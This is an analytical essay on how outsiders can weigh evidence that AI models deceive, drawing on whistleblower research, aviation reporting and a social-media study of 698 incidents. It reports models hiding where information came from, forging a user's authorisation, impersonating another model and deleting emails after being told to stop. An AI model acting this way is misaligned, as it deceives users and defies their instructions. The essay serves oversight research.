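Anonymous reports are harder to fit into this scheme because readers have little to base their guesses on. Suppose a reader thinks that a journalist would hear about cover stories with probability 0.3 if internal models write them and 0.1 if they do not. The ratio is 3, so the report raises an initial belief of 30% to 56%. A more sceptical reader, who thinks worried employees often mistake terse reasoning for a cover story, might replace 0.1 with 0.2 and end at 39%. Axios gave too few details in November to show which reader is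 closer to the truth. A quoted transcript that the reporter had checked would help, because someone who had misunderstood the behaviour would be less likely to have one.

The claim also has to be precise, because an admission that makes it nearly certain a model sometimes deceives may provide little evidence about whether it does so often.

### When silence is informative

Silence also has a likelihood ratio, but it is informative only if the reader had good reason to expect disclosure. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer would disclose deception by its model in only 5% of cases. Hearing nothing then lowers the reader's probability of deception from 30% to 29%. If the developer would disclose it in 80% of cases, silence lowers that probability to 8%, as much as the reviewer's clean verdict did.

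Disclosure is likely only if someone notices the deception, has a duty or motive to report it, and is able to do so. Companies' published promises rarely establish that duty or motive. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" made it hard to determine whether a company had kept its commitments. If a company with such a framework never announces a pause, outsiders cannot tell whether it found no reason to pause or found one and carried on. The grades cover what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do.

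A specific public arrangement can make silence more telling, as when Anthropic let METR say publicly that a review was under way.

Company hotlines for reporting misconduct raise the same problem. According to NAVEX Global (2018), which sells such hotlines, many executive teams said their goal was to receive no reports. A company can easily achieve this by not telling staff the hotline exists. Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* points out that a large number of reports is also ambiguous, since it could mean that misconduct is common or that employees trust the system.

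*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) has the best data on this, covering nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed US companies. According to a Security Magazine article about research on NAVEX's data, companies with busier hotlines tended to receive smaller fines from regulators. This is only a correlation, and well-run companies may both encourage reports and break fewer rules. But it is one more reason not to assume that the AI developer with the most published incidents has the worst models.

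### Second-hand reports and famous whistleblowers

The hotline research suggests that a source who only heard about a deceptive model from a colleague may deserve more weight than many people would give them. In more than two million reports, according to Security Magazine, second-hand reports were 47.7% more likely than first-hand ones to be substantiated, meaning that the company's management investigated and upheld them.

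This figure is relative, so it could describe a rise from 30% to 44% or from 50% to 74%, a difference that matters to someone deciding whether to believe a report. Management was also judging complaints about its own company, so a complaint it rejected may still have been true. People with second-hand information may wait until they have heard a story from several colleagues before reporting it, so the finding might not apply to someone repeating a single rumour.

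NAVEX's *Throw Out Your Assumptions About Whistleblowing* recommends using a second-hand report to start an investigation, but not taking decisive action based on that report alone. A company can follow this advice by finding the original witness, but a newspaper reader has to rely on the reporter to have done so.

Research on individual whistleblowers has a different weakness. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, drew a random sample from two public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. The researchers spent between 90 minutes and three hours on a typical case, using interviews and press reports to fill in 58 fields. Where the sources left something unclear, they gave a range:

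| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Worked for the organisation they reported | At least 90% |
| Had at least partly moral motives | At least 87% |
| Had a grudge | At least 33% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Suffered harm to their career | 43–57% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |

The sample is small and contains only famous cases in which the whistleblower succeeded, so it cannot show how often whistleblowers are right. The low share who sought anonymity is probably also misleading, as Beri and Baker acknowledge, because anonymous people seldom become famous. All four who wanted anonymity got it at first, but two later lost it.

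The study is more useful for judging whether an insider would speak at all. At least 43% of these whistleblowers feared retaliation, and at least 40% doubted that anyone would act on their reports. They spoke anyway, but colleagues with the same fears may have kept quiet. The absence of a whistleblower at an AI company is therefore weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

A third or more of these successful whistleblowers had a grudge, so a company can't show that a claim is false just by showing that the critic is disgruntled. But the study has no comparison group of people whose claims were wrong, so it can't show whether a grudge makes a claim less likely to be true.

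### What aviation learns from confidential reports

Aviation has collected confidential reports for much longer. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the US aviation regulator since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others describe dangerous situations, and NASA removes identifying details before adding the reports to a public database. If someone promptly reports an unintentional violation, the regulator will generally waive the penalty, though not for accidents or crimes.

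Suppose three crews report nearly taking a wrong turn because of the same sign. The airport now knows that the sign can confuse crews, and it can replace the sign. It does not know how many crews read the sign correctly, or how many misread it and did not report it. NASA warns users of the database that the number of reports about a problem does not show how common it is.

A similar system for AI could show that a kind of deception exists, but several things that make the aviation system work are missing:

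- Pilots usually know when they have nearly hit something, but an engineer whom a model has successfully deceived does not know it.
- Thousands of crews fly similar aircraft, so a report without names could have come from many people. Only three employees may have seen the results of an unusual AI test.
- Investigators can compare a pilot's account with radar data and air traffic control recordings, which the airline does not control. The developer usually holds all the records of an internal model.
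- The aviation regulator can promise not to impose its own penalties. An AI researcher is more likely to fear dismissal, which a government can restrict by law but cannot simply waive.

Comparisons with older whistleblower cases have limits too. Fraud and safety violations were the most common wrongdoing in Beri and Baker's sample, and documents can often prove them. A chain of thought is open to more interpretation, and the behaviour it shows may not be illegal. Among cases with a known duration, the wrongdoing lasted a median of about three years. A developer may replace a model within months, before anyone has finished checking a report about it.

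### Nearly 700 cases that needed no insider

Users of released products can publish evidence without a company's permission. For *Scheming in the wild* (2026), Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs searched the social network X for such evidence and found 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026 in which an AI system appeared to act against its user's or developer's intentions, conceal something, or both. All three work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, and the UK AI Security Institute funded the project.

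They selected the incidents in four steps:

| Step | Rule | Number left |
|---|---|---|
| Search | The post mentions AI, contains a word suggesting scheming or a reaction such as shock, and includes an image or a link to a chat | 3,391,950 |
| First screening | A cheap language model removes irrelevant posts but keeps doubtful ones | 183,420 |
| Scoring | Claude Opus 4.6 scores the evidence from 0 to 9, and posts with at least 5 stay in | 895 |
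| Merging | Posts about the same incident count once | 698 |

Some of the cases closely resemble what insiders have described. Google's Gemini used stored information about a user's experience with a software tool. When the user asked how it knew, its visible reasoning included a plan to hide the source, and it claimed to have logically inferred the information. Claude wrote itself a message authorising it to publish a website, then told the user that the message had come from them. An agent running on the Chinese model Kimi pretended to be Claude Opus for seven hours.

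The 698 incidents that Shaffer Shane and colleagues counted include open disobedience as well as deception. In one, an agent kept deleting emails after its user told it to stop. Most of the incidents (516) scored 5, the lowest passing score. A 5 means that innocent explanations seem less plausible than misbehaviour, but that the evidence is incomplete, the behaviour is minor or the post's credibility is in some doubt. A threshold of 6 would leave 182 incidents, of which one scored 8 and none scored 9.

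The researchers checked the scoring on 52 posts. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, two human experts agreed with each other at 0.70, and Opus 4.6 agreed with their consensus at 0.77. That is reassuring about the model's judgement of a typical post, but 52 posts is a small check for a search of 183,420. If the model wrongly passed one post in 1,000, it would produce about 183 false cases, a fifth of the 895. The researchers told the model to choose the lower score when in doubt, which should have reduced such errors.

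Other errors could come from the posts. People can fake screenshots, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues could verify few of the stories behind them. Several cases rely on the model's confession after the user confronted it, and a model may agree with a false accusation. Many incidents could also be malfunctions. An agent that says it saved a file when it did not may be lying, or it may have lost track of what it did. The researchers call this ambiguity perhaps the most fundamental difficulty in interpreting their data.

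The study also cannot give a rate of incidents, because nobody outside the companies knows how many conversations took place without one. X users are disproportionately technology professionals, and many people who see something odd never post about it. The researchers believe the true number of incidents is almost certainly higher, but they cannot say by how much.

Monthly incidents rose from 65 to 319 during the study, while the number of posts that passed the first screening grew only by a factor of 1.7. More talk about scheming is therefore less likely to be the only reason for the rise. Models may have behaved worse, but people were also giving more work to agents that can delete files and send messages, and users may have become better at documenting problems.

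The project has continued as the Loss of Control Observatory, which recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). June's count must therefore have been well below the 319 recorded in the last month of the original study. Unless the method changed, the monthly count has fallen as well as risen, so a single month's jump is a poor guide to how models are changing. Most of the year's incidents came from software developers, according to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026).

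As with anonymous reports, a later account stated the findings more strongly than the study did. OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), an incident-monitor entry with an AI-generated summary, says that the study "documented" nearly 700 real-world cases. The study itself says that scheming is difficult to establish conclusively in any individual incident, and that its method cannot reliably track changes in models' tendencies.

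This is still good evidence that released models sometimes mislead their users. It comes from many people who did not get their information from a developer, and a few genuine transcripts would be enough. It is much weaker evidence about the internal models that Axios's sources described.

### Checking a claim without exposing its source

To settle a claim about an internal model, someone has to examine the company's records. Three kinds of proposal would allow this while protecting the source, the company's secrets or both.

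Beri and Baker recommend a central government whistleblower office for the AI industry. It would accept anonymous tips through a lawyer or an online platform, protect whistleblowers from retaliation, and advise people who are unsure whether a rule has been broken. It would also pay whistleblowers a share of any resulting penalty. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays them 10% to 30% of the penalty.

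The main difficulty is that the office would have to check a tip against the developer's records, and requesting one particular transcript would reveal which test had leaked. The office could instead request every run from the same month, or a large sample that includes the right one. But then its staff would have to search a great deal of material for the relevant passages and interpret them for every tip they took seriously.

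The SEC's experience suggests how much work checking reports could be. It received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and gave awards to 47 people. The other tips were not all false, since a true tip may not lead to a penalty, but somebody had to read them. Beri and Baker argue that the number of false tips matters less than how many lead to a wrongful penalty. That is a good argument if the office receiving the tips has enough skilled staff, but critics say the SEC's does not. Rewards would also do little for an insider whose company has broken no rule, because there would be no penalty to share.

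An insider could leave a sealed copy of a transcript with a court or regulator, which would open it only under agreed conditions, such as when a second insider deposits evidence about the same model. Nobody would then have to be the first to speak publicly.

A developer could use a version of this without revealing its logs. It would compute a hash of each day's logs, which is a short string that changes if anyone alters even one character, and give only the hash to an outside body, which could not reconstruct the logs from it. If investigators later obtained the logs, they could compute the hash again and see whether it matched. A deposited hash could also show whether a developer had changed the unredacted safety documents that California requires it to keep.

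A seal protects a record only from the moment of deposit, however, and cannot show that the record was accurate or complete to begin with. A hash of the Hugging Face agents' transcripts would have preserved the false entries in them. An insider could deposit only the one alarming transcript out of 10,000, and a company could deposit all the others. Copying the record may also break a confidentiality agreement or expose the insider.

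Inspectors could read raw reasoning and logs at the developer's offices without taking copies, then publish conclusions that leave out trade secrets. METR worked in roughly this way at OpenAI, though with less access than METR itself had called for. Inspectors with a tip can examine many episodes, including the one it describes, without saying which one they are looking for.

The most serious objection is that the company decides what outsiders can inspect. OpenAI accidentally left out most of the relevant activity when it first selected transcripts for METR, and a dishonest company could do this deliberately.

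*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates two tasks for inspectors, who have to check that what a company declares is true and that it has left nothing undeclared. For agreements between countries, the paper suggests measuring the work that AI chips do, for example from their power use, and comparing it with the work a company has declared. Any large gap would point to hidden activity. But much of the technology is unfinished, and the proposal concerns thousands of chips running for months, so a test in which a model wrote a few hundred cover stories would be far too small to show up.

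Staff may know about such a test, so inspectors could interview them. Baker and colleagues consider interviews relatively simple, but say their effectiveness depends on whether people involved in a violation can lie without being caught. Inspectors can also draw their own random sample of runs directly from the company's systems, which gives the company less control over what they see. If the company refuses and the agreement lets inspectors say so publicly, the refusal is also evidence, but it is fairly weak, since a company with an honest model may also want to keep its customers' data out of the sample.
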